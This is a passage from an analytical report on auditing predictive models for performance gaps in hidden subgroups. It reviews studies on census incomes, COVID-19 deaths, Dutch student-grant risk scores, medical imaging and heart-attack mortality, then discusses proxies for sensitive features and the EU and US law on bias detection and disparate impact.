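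The narrower view reserves fairness for characteristics with a special legal or moral status. The auditor in Kearns and colleagues' method is given only protected attributes. One reason to prefer this limit is that, as noted earlier, without some restriction on groups, every imperfect model is unfair to the people it gets wrong. Those people may have only bad luck in common, so a rule that protects every possible group is a rule against large errors. Chen and colleagues also warn that in some fields, differences in predictive accuracy may not be discriminatory.

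A membership rule partly answers this objection. It defines the group by its members' inputs, and the auditor tests the gap on new people, so the members have something in common besides bad luck. Whether the gap is unfair still depends on how much the errors harm people and how easily the developer could prevent them. If a music service recommends worse songs to people who recently moved, most people would call it a quality problem. If lenders wrongly reject recent movers because their models ignore earlier addresses, the same people may be refused repeatedly for a reason the lenders could fix. Calling that unfair seems reasonable even if recent movers have no special protection.

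## What audits with discovered groups have found

Researchers have searched for hidden groups in real data on incomes, student grants and, most often, medicine. Few of these studies both split people by how their outcomes are predicted and measured a performance gap on new data.

| Data | Basis of the groups | What the researchers compared | New data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US incomes, 1994 | Mechanism | Coefficients of the group models | No |
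| COVID-19 deaths in Brazil, 2020 | Mechanism | Most important features in each group | No |
| Dutch student grants, 2014 and 2019 | Inputs, guided by the rate of high-risk scores | Share of students with a high-risk score | Yes |
| Chest X-rays and skin lesions | Image features and the model's predictions | Accuracy and related measures | Yes |
| Deaths after a heart attack, 1990–93 | Errors | Predicted and actual deaths | Yes |
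| US health insurance and hospital readmissions | Loss of accuracy after a model moved | Accuracy in the old and new location | Yes |

### Incomes in the 1994 census survey

Liu and colleagues ran the IM algorithm with linear models and two groups on Adult, a dataset widely used in fairness research. The data come from the US Census Bureau's 1994 Current Population Survey, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

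The groups differed mainly in capital gain, the profit from selling assets such as shares. The fitted model's predictions depended mostly on capital gain for people with high gains, but also on sex and marital status for people with low gains. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of potential discrimination against people with low capital gains.

The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that the best linear model differs between the two groups. If nearly everyone with a large capital gain earns more than $50,000, no other feature can improve the prediction much in that group. Sex would then get little weight there, even if it affected pay equally in both groups.

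The groups differ mostly in the range of a single input, so they may share one mechanism, as in the example of Y = |X|. Capital gain might determine the prediction above some threshold, while other features matter below it. Decision trees could represent this as one mechanism, so repeating the search with them would show whether the groups remain.

The weight on sex means that men and women with otherwise the same recorded features had different chances of earning more than $50,000. Unequal pay could cause this, but so could differences in work experience or job duties that the survey did not record, so the weight does not prove discrimination.

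The researchers did not compare a pooled model's errors across the groups. An auditor could do this fairly easily, because capital gain is a recorded input and can be used to assign new people to groups without knowing their incomes. But the result would describe the US labor market of 1994, when $50,000 bought more than $100,000 does today.

### COVID-19 deaths in Brazil

Liu and colleagues also applied the algorithm to 6,882 Brazilian patients who tested positive for COVID-19 between February 27 and May 4, 2020. The task was to predict who died, using age, sex, symptoms and existing illnesses. After the search ended with three groups, they fitted a logistic regression to each one and listed the six features with the largest coefficients. The ages in the table are for the patients in each group who died.

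| Patients | Top six features, in order |
|---|---|
| Mostly over 70 | Blood oxygen, diabetes, kidney disease, neurological disease, lung disease, heart disease |
| Around 60 | Diabetes, blood oxygen, neurological disease, heart disease, lung disease, kidney disease |
| Middle-aged | Fever, cough, kidney disease, vomiting, shortness of breath, diarrhea |
| Everyone (pooled model) | Blood oxygen, kidney disease, neurological disease, diabetes, lung disease, heart disease |

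The middle-aged group's list contains five symptoms, none of which is in the pooled model's list. The researchers warn that doctors might therefore underestimate the risk for younger patients with severe symptoms but no chronic illness. If the group is real, a pooled model could also underestimate that risk.

The models for the two older groups have the same six features as the pooled model, in a different order. By the researchers' own rule, similar models suggest that the search has split one group in two, so the evidence for different mechanisms comes mainly from the middle-aged group.

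That group could be partly an artifact, because the search used the outcomes. Suppose vomiting is unrelated to death, and there are 100 patients for each combination of vomiting or not and dying or surviving. The algorithm can group the patients who vomited and died with those who did neither. Vomiting then predicts death perfectly in this group and survival perfectly in the other. Half the patients in each group died, so the regularizer does not penalize the split. One way to check for this in the Brazilian data is to see whether fever and vomiting have negative coefficients in the older groups.

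The researchers say that the middle-aged patients who died had no underlying diseases, yet kidney disease has the third-largest coefficient in that group. Either some of those who died did have kidney disease, or its coefficient is negative, as if the disease protected patients, which makes little medical sense.

Liu and colleagues cite medical studies to support the role of digestive symptoms. In one study of 29,393 patients in China, those with both fever and digestive symptoms had a higher risk of death, but so did those with fever alone, so it is unclear whether the digestive symptoms mattered. Other studies they cite link these symptoms to more severe illness. These studies make vomiting and diarrhea plausible risk factors but do not show that they work differently in a separate group of patients.

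Liu and Cui later wrote that the groups indicate distinct causes of death and could support tailored treatment. They based this on average ages, illnesses and symptoms among the patients who died. A group of older patients will usually have more chronic illness whatever its members die of, so these averages are weak evidence about causes. Testing the pooled model on new patients from each group would have been more informative, but would have required a rule for assigning them to groups. Liu and Cui acknowledge that most demonstrations in this field have been small or specific to one domain.

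### The Dutch student grant checks

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency DUO used a risk score to help decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. DUO scored more than 350,000 students. An audit using national statistics later found that the score disadvantaged students who were born outside Europe or had at least one parent who was. In 2024 the government apologized and announced €61 million in compensation.

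Holstege and colleagues then examined whether a clustering tool could have revealed the problem without data on migration background. DUO calculated each student's risk score by adding points for age and distance to the parents' address, sometimes with extra points for inconsistent records, and multiplying the total by a factor for the type of education. The factor was 1.2 for the lowest vocational programs and 0.8 for universities. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. Without extra points, a 21-year-old living 3 km from their parents was high-risk in the lowest vocational programs, with a score of 78, but not at university, with a score of 52.

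The tool, hierarchical bias-aware clustering, found three clusters among the 214,599 students from 2014 with a usable score.

| Typical students | Number | High-risk score | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, often living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Often vocational students living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

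The gap persisted in the data the researchers had set aside. Of the 6,914 students in the third cluster there, 49% had a high-risk score, compared with 14% of everyone else. The 2019 data, split into two clusters, showed a similar gap. In the set-aside part, 46% of students in one cluster and 17% in the other had a high-risk score. (The paper's table gives the difference as 22 points instead of 29, apparently because it repeats a number from 2014.) An estimated 36% of students in the first of these clusters and 14% in the second had a non-European background.

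The researchers did not know individual students' backgrounds, but Statistics Netherlands gave them the share of students with a non-European background for each combination of education, age and distance. Students with the same combination are always in the same cluster, so averaging these shares should give quite accurate figures for whole clusters. The researchers cannot tell from these shares whether DUO treated students with the same combination differently.

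The most-flagged cluster only roughly matches the disadvantaged group. About 59% of its members had a Dutch or European background. Based on the figures in the table, it contained about 14,000 of the roughly 41,000 students with a non-European background, or 35%. About half of those students were in the middle cluster.

The 35-point gap between clusters is much larger than the gap by migration background. If background made no difference within each cluster, about 28% of students with a non-European background and 18% of the others would have had a high-risk score. The true difference could be larger, because students with a non-European background may have been concentrated in the highest-scoring combinations within each cluster. Even so, reporting the 35-point gap as a measure of ethnic disparity would probably exaggerate that disparity.

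Finding a gap was also almost inevitable, because the tool grouped students by the same features that almost entirely determined the score. The test on new data confirms that the clusters were stable, but any rule that gives students different scores would show gaps of this kind. The cluster with the highest scores also had by far the largest share of students with a non-European background, which is more informative than the gap itself. This finding would have given DUO a reason to investigate, but only after someone compared the clusters with data on migration background.

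Because DUO had outcomes for so few students, the audit measured how often students had a high-risk score, not how often the score was wrong. The results therefore do not show whether students in the third cluster were more likely to have claimed the grant improperly, or whether the prediction mechanism differed between clusters.

### Chest X-rays and skin lesions

In a 2025 conference paper, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues compared discovered groups with groups based on recorded information such as age and sex. They trained one model to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and another to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions.

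The researchers used a mixture model to sort the images into 15 clusters, based on the medical model's predicted probabilities and features from CLIP, a general-purpose image model. The mixture model did not use the diagnoses, so it could not sort images by whether the medical model's prediction was right. The researchers fitted the clusters on one set of images and measured accuracy on another.

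Accuracy was about 90% in most of the discovered X-ray groups, but below 60% in some. No group based on recorded information had accuracy that low. In the worst skin lesion group, accuracy was 5%. That group contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so the model must have called almost all of the benign lesions malignant.

This result arises partly because the clusters depend on the model's predictions, so a cluster can consist almost entirely of positive predictions. When malignant lesions are rare, most of those predictions may be false alarms, which would give the cluster very low accuracy. The finding shows that the model produces many false alarms, but not necessarily that it performs poorly on a particular kind of lesion or patient.

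*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) examined the X-ray groups in more detail. In the table, sensitivity is the share of enlarged hearts that the model detected. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with an enlarged heart gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without.

| | Discovered groups | Recorded groups |
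|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 15 | 17 |
| Images per group | 223 to 4,354 | 711 to 18,894 |
| Images with an enlarged heart | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |
| Accuracy | 61% to 92% | 80% to 94% |
| Sensitivity | 10% to 98% | 39% to 60% |
| AUROC | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Groups with a significant difference in accuracy | 11 | 8 |

The discovered groups clearly differ more than the recorded ones, but the comparison favors them because small groups vary more by chance. Most of the recorded groups were large because each was based on a single characteristic. It would be fairer to compare the discovered groups with groups that combine characteristics, such as older women with a particular type of X-ray.

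In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model again made mostly positive predictions. It detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly classified only 2% of the normal ones. About 61% of the group's images showed an enlarged heart, so predicting one for nearly every image was right about 61% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model that gave every image in the group a probability of 61% would have had the same accuracy.

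Bissoto and colleagues argue that differences in how common the disease is cannot explain all the gaps, because sensitivity and AUROC also vary. But grouping images by their predicted scores changes these measures too. Sensitivity is close to 100% among positive predictions and close to zero among negative ones, however good the model is. AUROC tends to fall because the grouping has already separated the easy cases, leaving images with similar scores in each group. Only the worst group differed significantly in AUROC. An auditor could check whether the model is overconfident in that group by comparing its average predicted probability with the 61% who had an enlarged heart.

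Two other groups are more useful to developers. One had an accuracy of 76% and contained many patients with pacemakers, and the researchers suspect that the model relied on the pacemaker. The other was associated with men with a high body mass index. The model found only 10% of the enlarged hearts in this group, compared with 47% overall. The 95% interval runs from about zero to 20%, so the sensitivity is low even allowing for the small number of cases. Unusual predicted scores were not a prominent feature of this group, so the grouping method is a less likely explanation for the low sensitivity.

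In the X-ray data, the discovered groups mostly reflected how the image was taken, such as from the front or the side. In the skin data, they followed the color and size of the lesion. The groups had little to do with sex, age or ethnicity. Some groups remained unexplained. For example, two groups of side-view X-rays had similar recorded characteristics but differed in accuracy by 6 percentage points.

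The groups also depended on the image model. Replacing CLIP with a version trained on biomedical data left the performance gaps similar but changed the groups' characteristics. Four groups were now associated with lung disease, compared with none before. A new group of older patients appeared, in which the model found only 17% of enlarged hearts, and the link with body mass index disappeared. An auditor using only one image model would have missed one of these two groups.

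### Deaths after a heart attack

Neher and Wolfson looked for groups whose risk of death a model predicted wrongly. They used data from GUSTO-I, a trial that enrolled heart attack patients in 15 countries between 1990 and 1993, and analyzed only the 30,510 patients who received one of two clot-dissolving drugs. They used 20% of the data to train six models to predict death within 30 days, another 60% to search for groups, and the remaining 20% to check the results.

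Their method, the unfairness tree, sorts patients by one feature at a time and compares the share of all actual deaths in each range of values with the share of all predicted deaths. For example, if patients under 60 account for 30% of actual deaths but only 20% of predicted ones, the model underestimates their risk relative to older patients'. The tree then grows as in FairTree. To avoid confusing prediction errors with the effect of treatment, the researchers estimated each patient's risk under the older of the two drugs, streptokinase.

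The six models had similar overall performance, with AUROCs between about 0.78 and 0.82, but all made systematic errors for some groups of patients. One, a logistic regression with 17 predictors, substantially underestimated the risk for 5,013 patients outside the US who had no earlier cardiovascular disease and a longer time to relief. It overestimated the risk for 5,993 US patients with less severe heart failure and certain infarct locations. Most groups were defined by at least three features, so checking one feature at a time would not have identified them.

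Errors in the new data were similar to those in the discovery data, especially after the researchers excluded groups with fewer than 50 patients. This is good evidence that many of the gaps were real. However, the groups depended on the performance measure, so a hospital that cared about missed deaths would have found different groups from one that cared about accurate probabilities.

These gaps may reflect the models' limitations more than different mechanisms. The simplest models, based only on age and the severity of heart failure, tended to have larger errors than models with more predictors, as one would expect if the simple models left out relevant information.

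Another clinical audit, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), looks for groups on which several models disagree. It found the clearest evidence of disagreement in a broad group of patients with cardiac diagnoses, while results for smaller cardiac groups were less certain. Disagreement is a useful warning because at least one model must be wrong about some patients' risks, but it does not show which one, and models that agree can also all be wrong.

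### Audits that test for a changed mechanism

In the insurance and hospital experiments described earlier, Singh and colleagues came closest to combining a difference in mechanism with a performance gap on new data. They tested whether a changed mechanism had made a model less accurate for some group when the model was used in a new location.

In this audit, the researchers already knew which two populations to compare, so they only had to find which people the change affected most. An audit with the IM algorithm, by contrast, has to find a hidden minority within one dataset.

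In the hospital example, a readmission model was moved from an academic hospital, with data on 7,468 patients, to a hospital for underserved patients, with data on 6,515. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall but by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the second hospital's patients. The tests found harm from both changed inputs and a changed mechanism, but the leading explanation for both was the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted differently. The mechanism can therefore appear to differ because the same column means different things in two places, even if the patients' actual risks are the same.

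ROME learns from a single population hidden groups that have different mechanisms, but its tests on real data compared errors only across groups the researchers had defined. Applying its membership probabilities to new people and comparing a pooled model's errors across the learned groups would complete the audit that Liu and colleagues proposed.

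## When the groups follow sensitive features or their proxies

After measuring a gap, the auditor has to find out who is in the badly served group. Its members may share a sensitive feature such as ethnicity, or a proxy for one, such as a postcode. People disagree about whether a developer should stop using such a feature or use it more carefully.

### Ranking features by the heterogeneity they bring

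To rank features as Liu and colleagues suggest, an auditor can apply their definition of predictive heterogeneity to a split by one recorded feature Z, instead of searching for the best split. The feature's score is

h(Z) = I_V(X → Y | Z) − I_V(X → Y).

In practice, the auditor can calculate it as follows:

1. Divide people by the values of Z, using bands for a continuous feature such as age.
2. Fit one model to everyone and a separate model to each part. Do the same with constant predictions, which ignore the inputs.
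3. On people left out of the fitting, measure how much the separate models reduce the loss compared with the single model, and how much the separate constants reduce it compared with the single constant.
4. Subtract the constants' reduction from the models' reduction.

Using new people in step 3 matters most for features with many values. With 200 postcodes and five people in each, a separate model for each postcode would fit mostly noise, and postcode would probably rank first if the features were compared on the training data.

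Suppose a lender uses current income (X) to predict how well 1,000 applicants will repay (Y). High income predicts good repayment for the 800 applicants with steady pay, but poor repayment for the 200 seasonal workers, whose income peaks just before the lean months. As in the 80/20 example, Y = X for the steady earners and Y = −X for the seasonal workers, and X has the same distribution in every group. A feature's score is then four times the variance of the seasonal workers' share across the feature's values.

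Suppose also that 400 applicants have a migration background, and 38% of them are seasonal workers, compared with 8% of the others. One district is home to 300 of the applicants with a migration background and 100 of those without. Among applicants with the same background, the share of seasonal workers is the same inside and outside the district.

| Feature | Share of seasonal workers | Score |
|---|---|---|
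| Type of pay (seasonal or steady) | 100% and 0% | 0.64 |
| Migration background (yes or no) | 38% and 8% | 0.086 |
| District (inside or outside) | 30.5% and 13% | 0.029 |

If the lender records the type of pay, which is the cause, it ranks first. If the lender doesn't record it, migration background ranks first, although it is only correlated with the cause. If the lender records neither, the district ranks first as a proxy for migration background.

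Comparing the top score with the heterogeneity of the best possible split can reveal this problem. Here the best split gains 0.64, and migration background accounts for only 13% of that. This low share suggests that the data don't include the real cause, or that the search has partly sorted people by noise.

The score can also miss an important feature. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, the slope is 1.5 for women and 0.5 for men, and X has a variance of 1 in both groups but a mean that is 1 higher for women. Separate lines reduce the mean squared error by 0.25, but so do separate constants, because women's outcomes are higher on average. Sex therefore gets a score of zero. An auditor can avoid this by comparing a model that has separate intercepts with one that also has separate slopes, as psychologists do when they test for differential prediction. In this example, the separate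 slopes account for the whole improvement.

Some features matter only in combination, as race and sex did in the example of a model that accepts only Black men and white women. If a mechanism followed the same pattern, each feature alone would score zero. To find such combinations, the auditor can train a decision tree to predict the learned groups and check which features it uses. But when two features are closely correlated, the tree may use only one of them, and which one it uses could change with a slightly different sample.

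A feature's rank also differs from its weight in a model, because the rank measures how well the feature separates the learned groups. In the census income data, capital gain would probably rank first because it separated those groups, although sex and marital status had weight within one of them. An auditor should therefore check which features separate the groups and which ones the model uses within each group.

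### Two checks for a proxy

The auditor first checks how well the features in the membership rule predict the sensitive feature. In the lending example, guessing that everyone in the district has a migration background and nobody outside it does is right for 80% of applicants, compared with 60% for guessing that nobody has one. If the rule uses several features, the auditor can train a classifier on all of them and test it on new people. Checking the features one at a time is not enough, because several weak proxies can together predict the sensitive feature well.

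The second check is whether the gap persists among people with the same value of the sensitive feature. Let M₁ₛ be the error rate of group members with value s, M₀ₛ the error rate of everyone else with that value, and qₛ the share of the population with that value. The adjusted gap is

G_adj = Σₛ qₛ (M₁ₛ − M₀ₛ).

In the lending example, the pooled model's recommendations are wrong for every seasonal worker and right for everyone else, so a group's error rate equals its share of seasonal workers. If the learned group is the people in the district, its error rate is 30.5%, compared with 13% for people outside it, a gap of 17.5 percentage points. The table shows two situations that would produce this gap.

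| Applicants | Number | Error rate if background matters | Error rate if district matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration background, in the district | 300 | 38% | 30.5% |
| Migration background, elsewhere | 100 | 38% | 13% |
| No migration background, in the district | 100 | 8% | 30.5% |
| No migration background, elsewhere | 500 | 8% | 13% |

If migration background matters, the adjusted gap is zero and the district is only a proxy for background. The audit then understates the problem, because the gap between people with and without a migration background is 30 points. If the district matters, perhaps because seasonal employers are nearby, the adjusted gap is still 17.5 points.

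In that second situation, the model still makes more mistakes for people with a migration background (26% against 16%), because more of them live in the district. So if the gap remains large after adjustment, ethnicity alone doesn't explain the learned group, but there can still be a disparity by ethnicity.

With 1,000 people, the 95% margin of error on the adjusted gap is about 6 points, which is small enough to tell the two situations apart. The margin would be much wider if the district were a stronger proxy, because the check depends on people with less common combinations of district and migration background. If everyone in the district and nobody outside it had a migration background, the auditor could not separate the two features.

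The auditor can repeat the second check with other candidate causes. In this example, migration background makes no difference to the error rate among people with the same type of pay. That identifies seasonal pay as the feature the model needs, but it doesn't show whether anyone has been treated unfairly. If employers offer migrants only seasonal jobs, adjusting for the type of pay removes part of the disadvantage the audit is meant to find.

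### Why deleting a feature leaves its proxies at work

When a developer deletes a sensitive feature and retrains the model, some of that feature's weight shifts to features correlated with it. Suppose a model predicts monthly income for the same 1,000 applicants, and employers pay people with a migration background $600 less for the same work. If migration background is an input, a linear model subtracts $600 for it and gives the district no weight.

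Without migration background as an input, the district becomes useful for prediction. Inside the district, 75% of people have a migration background, so the model subtracts 0.75 × $600 = $450. Outside it, the share is one in six, so the model subtracts $100. The average prediction for people with a migration background is then $204 below the average for everyone else, about a third of the original difference. Predictions for the 100 people in the district without a migration background are $450 too low, although employers never paid them less.

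A real dataset has many proxies for a sensitive characteristic. Suppose the characteristic divides people into two equal groups, and a yes-or-no feature is true for 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Guessing a person's group from that feature is right 60% of the time. With 25 independent features of the same strength, a majority vote is right 85% of the time. Deleting the few strongest proxies would therefore not do much to prevent such guesses.

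Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose training with the sensitive feature and then averaging over it when making predictions. In the income example, the district's weight stays at zero, and the model subtracts the same $240 from everyone. This removes the influence of the feature and its proxies, at least in a linear model without interactions. But the developer needs the sensitive data, and the predictions for both groups are deliberately wrong on average.

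### The dispute over using sensitive features

There are good reasons to follow Liu and colleagues' advice to avoid the effects of sensitive features. A model that uses sex or ethnicity gives different predictions to two people whose data are otherwise the same, based on something neither can change. If past discrimination shaped the outcomes, the model also perpetuates it. In the income example, predicting $600 less for a migrant is accurate, but a lender that uses this prediction to set credit limits adds less access to credit to the disadvantage of a lower income. Smaller loans may then make it harder for the same people to start businesses or move to better jobs, which would make the next model's predictions look right.

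Using the feature can also be illegal. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex, and US credit rules bar lenders from scoring applicants on either. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums when the difference was statistically justified.

The main argument against leaving out a sensitive feature is that a model without it misjudges people when outcomes must be predicted differently for different groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among people who scored 7 out of 10, fewer than 50% of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and this gap of about two points held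 across the scale. A judge who treats equal scores equally is therefore harsher on women than their risk warrants. Taking sex into account would allow courts to detain fewer people, particularly women, without an increase in crime.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *State v. Loomis* (2016), finding that using gender made COMPAS more accurate. But in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court rejected an Oklahoma law that set a higher age for men to buy weak beer, even though police had arrested 2% of young men and only 0.18% of young women for drunk driving. A statistically true generalization can still be wrong about nearly everyone it covers. Recorded reoffending also depends on whom the police arrest, so part of the difference between men and women could come from policing. Anyone who accepts the argument for sex has to explain whether it also applies to race,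 where there is more reason to distrust arrest data.

In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the southern United States. Self-reported family history predicted cancer better for white participants than for Black participants, probably because it is less reliably documented for Black patients. A model without race underestimated the risk for Black participants. Adding race improved the fit (p < 0.001) and the ranking of risks among Black participants (p = 0.006). It also raised the proportion of the predicted high-risk group who were Black, and people in that group might then get more screening.

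A calculation shows how missing records can have this effect. Suppose 20% of people in each of two equally large groups have a family history, which doubles their risk from 1% to 2%. Group A's records are complete, but half of the family histories in group B are missing. Among people with no recorded history, the risk is 1% in A and 1.11% in B, because some people in B have an unrecorded history. A model that doesn't use group membership as an input predicts 1.06% for these people in both groups.

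Recording family history properly would help more than adjusting for race, since the adjustment raises the risk estimate for everyone in B without a recorded history instead of finding the people who actually have a family history. The adjustment would also become outdated as the records improved. But better records may take decades, and patients need decisions about screening now.

Other race adjustments have had the opposite effect on access to care. A 2009 equation for kidney function multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, which made their kidneys seem healthier. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got 20.9, just too high to join the transplant waiting list under the usual US threshold of 20. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker et al., 2021) introduced a replacement. Compared with direct measurements,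 the estimates from its creatinine equation were too low by a median of 3.6 for Black participants and too high by a median of 3.9 for others, so patients who are not Black are now the ones who might be treated too late.

Pfohl and colleagues give conditions that help explain these cases. They say accurate prediction for every group can be a reasonable fairness goal when people at higher risk benefit more from the intervention and there is no limit on how many can receive it. Cancer screening roughly meets these conditions. Detention doesn't, because it burdens the person detained, and neither does a transplant list, because there are too few kidneys.

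The advice to avoid sensitive features is therefore too general. It is sound when the outcome itself reflects unequal treatment, as pay may in the census data, but poor when the outcome is trustworthy, a model without those features misses people who need help, and no better measurement is available yet. In the lending example, the best answer is to record the type of pay, which would remove all of the errors without using migration background.

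### Risks created by the audit

Inferring ethnicity from names or addresses when nobody has recorded it creates sensitive data about people who never provided it, and the inferences will often be wrong. In the lending example, inferring background from the district is right for 80% of people, but it shrinks the measured gap from 30 points to 17.5. A lender could also use a classifier that infers ethnicity to discriminate. The Dutch audit avoided individual inferences by using group averages from the national statistics office, which is a good approach where such statistics exist.

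Publishing a description of the group can harm its members. Readers may take "the model makes more errors for migrants" to mean that migrants are unreliable, especially if the model predicts fraud or crime. A short label like "migrants" is also often inaccurate. A quarter of the people in the lender's district have no migration background, and a quarter of those with one live elsewhere. The report should therefore state the rule that defines the group, how far the group overlaps with the sensitive feature, and whether the model was too harsh or too lenient. Very small groups need extra care because readers might recognize individuals.

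Someone could also use the groups for purposes other than fairness. A lender that learns which applicants its model misjudges could improve the model, or it could stop lending to all of them, which might be cheaper. A competitor could target the same people with expensive loans, knowing they have trouble borrowing elsewhere. An auditor can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand who may see the membership rule and for what purpose, and by keeping it out of marketing and pricing systems.

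### Sensitive data and proxies in EU law

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Exceptions include explicit consent and a substantial public interest recognized in law. Age and gender are not special categories, as Holstege and colleagues point out, so an audit by age or sex usually needs only an ordinary legal basis.

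In a Lithuanian case about publishing the names of officials' partners, the Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 of the GDPR also covers data that reveal a sensitive characteristic indirectly. An auditor who predicts people's ethnicity for a proxy check should therefore assume that the predictions are special-category data.

The EU's AI Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them, permission to process such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. It has been in force since July 27, 2026, as IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* confirms. The processing must be strictly necessary, and all of these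 conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people have access, and the organization documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
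- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data.

The EU's data protection authorities had asked for strict necessity and a clearly limited scope in a January 2026 joint opinion, summarized by the National Law Review. Holstege and colleagues had called the relation between the AI Act and the GDPR uncertain. The new regulation makes it clearer by declaring bias detection a substantial public interest and linking the permission to the exception for such interests in Article 9 of the GDPR.

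A search for learned sub-populations fits these conditions quite well. The auditor can find the groups and measure the gap without sensitive data. If the gap is large and ordinary features do not explain it, the organization has a concrete reason to process sensitive data for the proxy check. If the search results were enough to settle the question, processing that data would be hard to justify.

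Independent auditors face more difficulty, because Article 4a mentions only providers and deployers (the organizations that use a system) and prohibits other parties from accessing the data. The safest arrangement is probably for the company to run the auditor's code and share only totals. The conditions on reuse and deletion apply only to the sensitive data, so a membership rule based on ordinary features could be kept after the audit. The GDPR's general limits on using personal data for new purposes would still apply when someone used the rule on real people.

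Article 4a does not require organizations newly covered by the permission to look for bias. The AI Act's main obligations for high-risk systems, which include examining data for bias, now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A separate proposal could further loosen the rules on personal data. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states agreed on their position on October 21, including on the use of personal data for AI training. Kitson (2026) reported in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* that the measure was still a proposal in late November.

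A company that deletes a sensitive feature can still be liable for using proxies for it. Under EU law, a neutral rule that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, even if unintentional. Holstege and colleagues cite a 2012 judgment on Spanish pensions, in which the Court of Justice found that a rule disadvantaging part-time workers discriminated against women, because women made up more than 80% of part-time workers. A company can defend such a rule by showing that it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

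This legal test concerns who is disadvantaged, and that isn't always the group with the most prediction errors. For this reason, Holstege and colleagues measured the rate of high-risk scores. An auditor who suspects indirect discrimination should report the share of unfavorable decisions alongside the error rates. A gap in errors can matter for the defense, because it is hard to argue that a rule is appropriate when it works badly for the disadvantaged group.

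### Disparate impact in the United States

Under disparate impact, the closest US equivalent to indirect discrimination, a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even without discriminatory intent. Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing it. An April 2025 executive order, which the Justice Department quotes in the Federal Register (2025), made it US policy to eliminate this kind of liability "to the maximum degree possible." That December, the department removed disparate impact from its own rules for federally funded programs.

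Other agencies followed in areas where predictive models are common:

- In credit, a rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the effects test on July 21, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not agree with the bureau's interpretation.
- In education, the federal department rescinded its rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
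- In health care, the federal department removed disparate impact from its rules on race, color and national origin, as described in LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. This affects clinical models at hospitals that receive federal money.
- In consumer protection, the Federal Trade Commission ended its enforcement in August, as reported by Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

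The changes in education and health care matter especially because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private parties cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, the civil rights law for federally funded programs. Without the agencies' rules, victims have little recourse under that law unless they can show that the discrimination was intentional.

In employment, the law has not changed. Disparate impact is in the text of Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination, so only Congress or the Supreme Court can remove it, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What’s Next?* explains. In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that unequal effects can serve only as evidence of intentional discrimination. The department considers liability based on effects alone unconstitutional, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate impact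 theory faces further federal scrutiny* (2026). The National Law Review points out that the opinion binds neither Congress nor the courts. The federal employment commission has also sent a proposal to withdraw its disparate-impact guidelines to the White House for review, as reported in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Some of the changes may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the credit rule on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* notes that this was the second such suit. States can also go further than the federal government, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among those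 with strict rules of their own.

A US company still has legal reasons to check for proxies. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and if a company learns from its audit that a feature mainly tracks race but keeps using it without a business reason, the audit report may become evidence of intent. The same law limits the remedies, because adding race to a lending model to close a gap would itself be unequal treatment.

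### Learned groups outside the protected grounds

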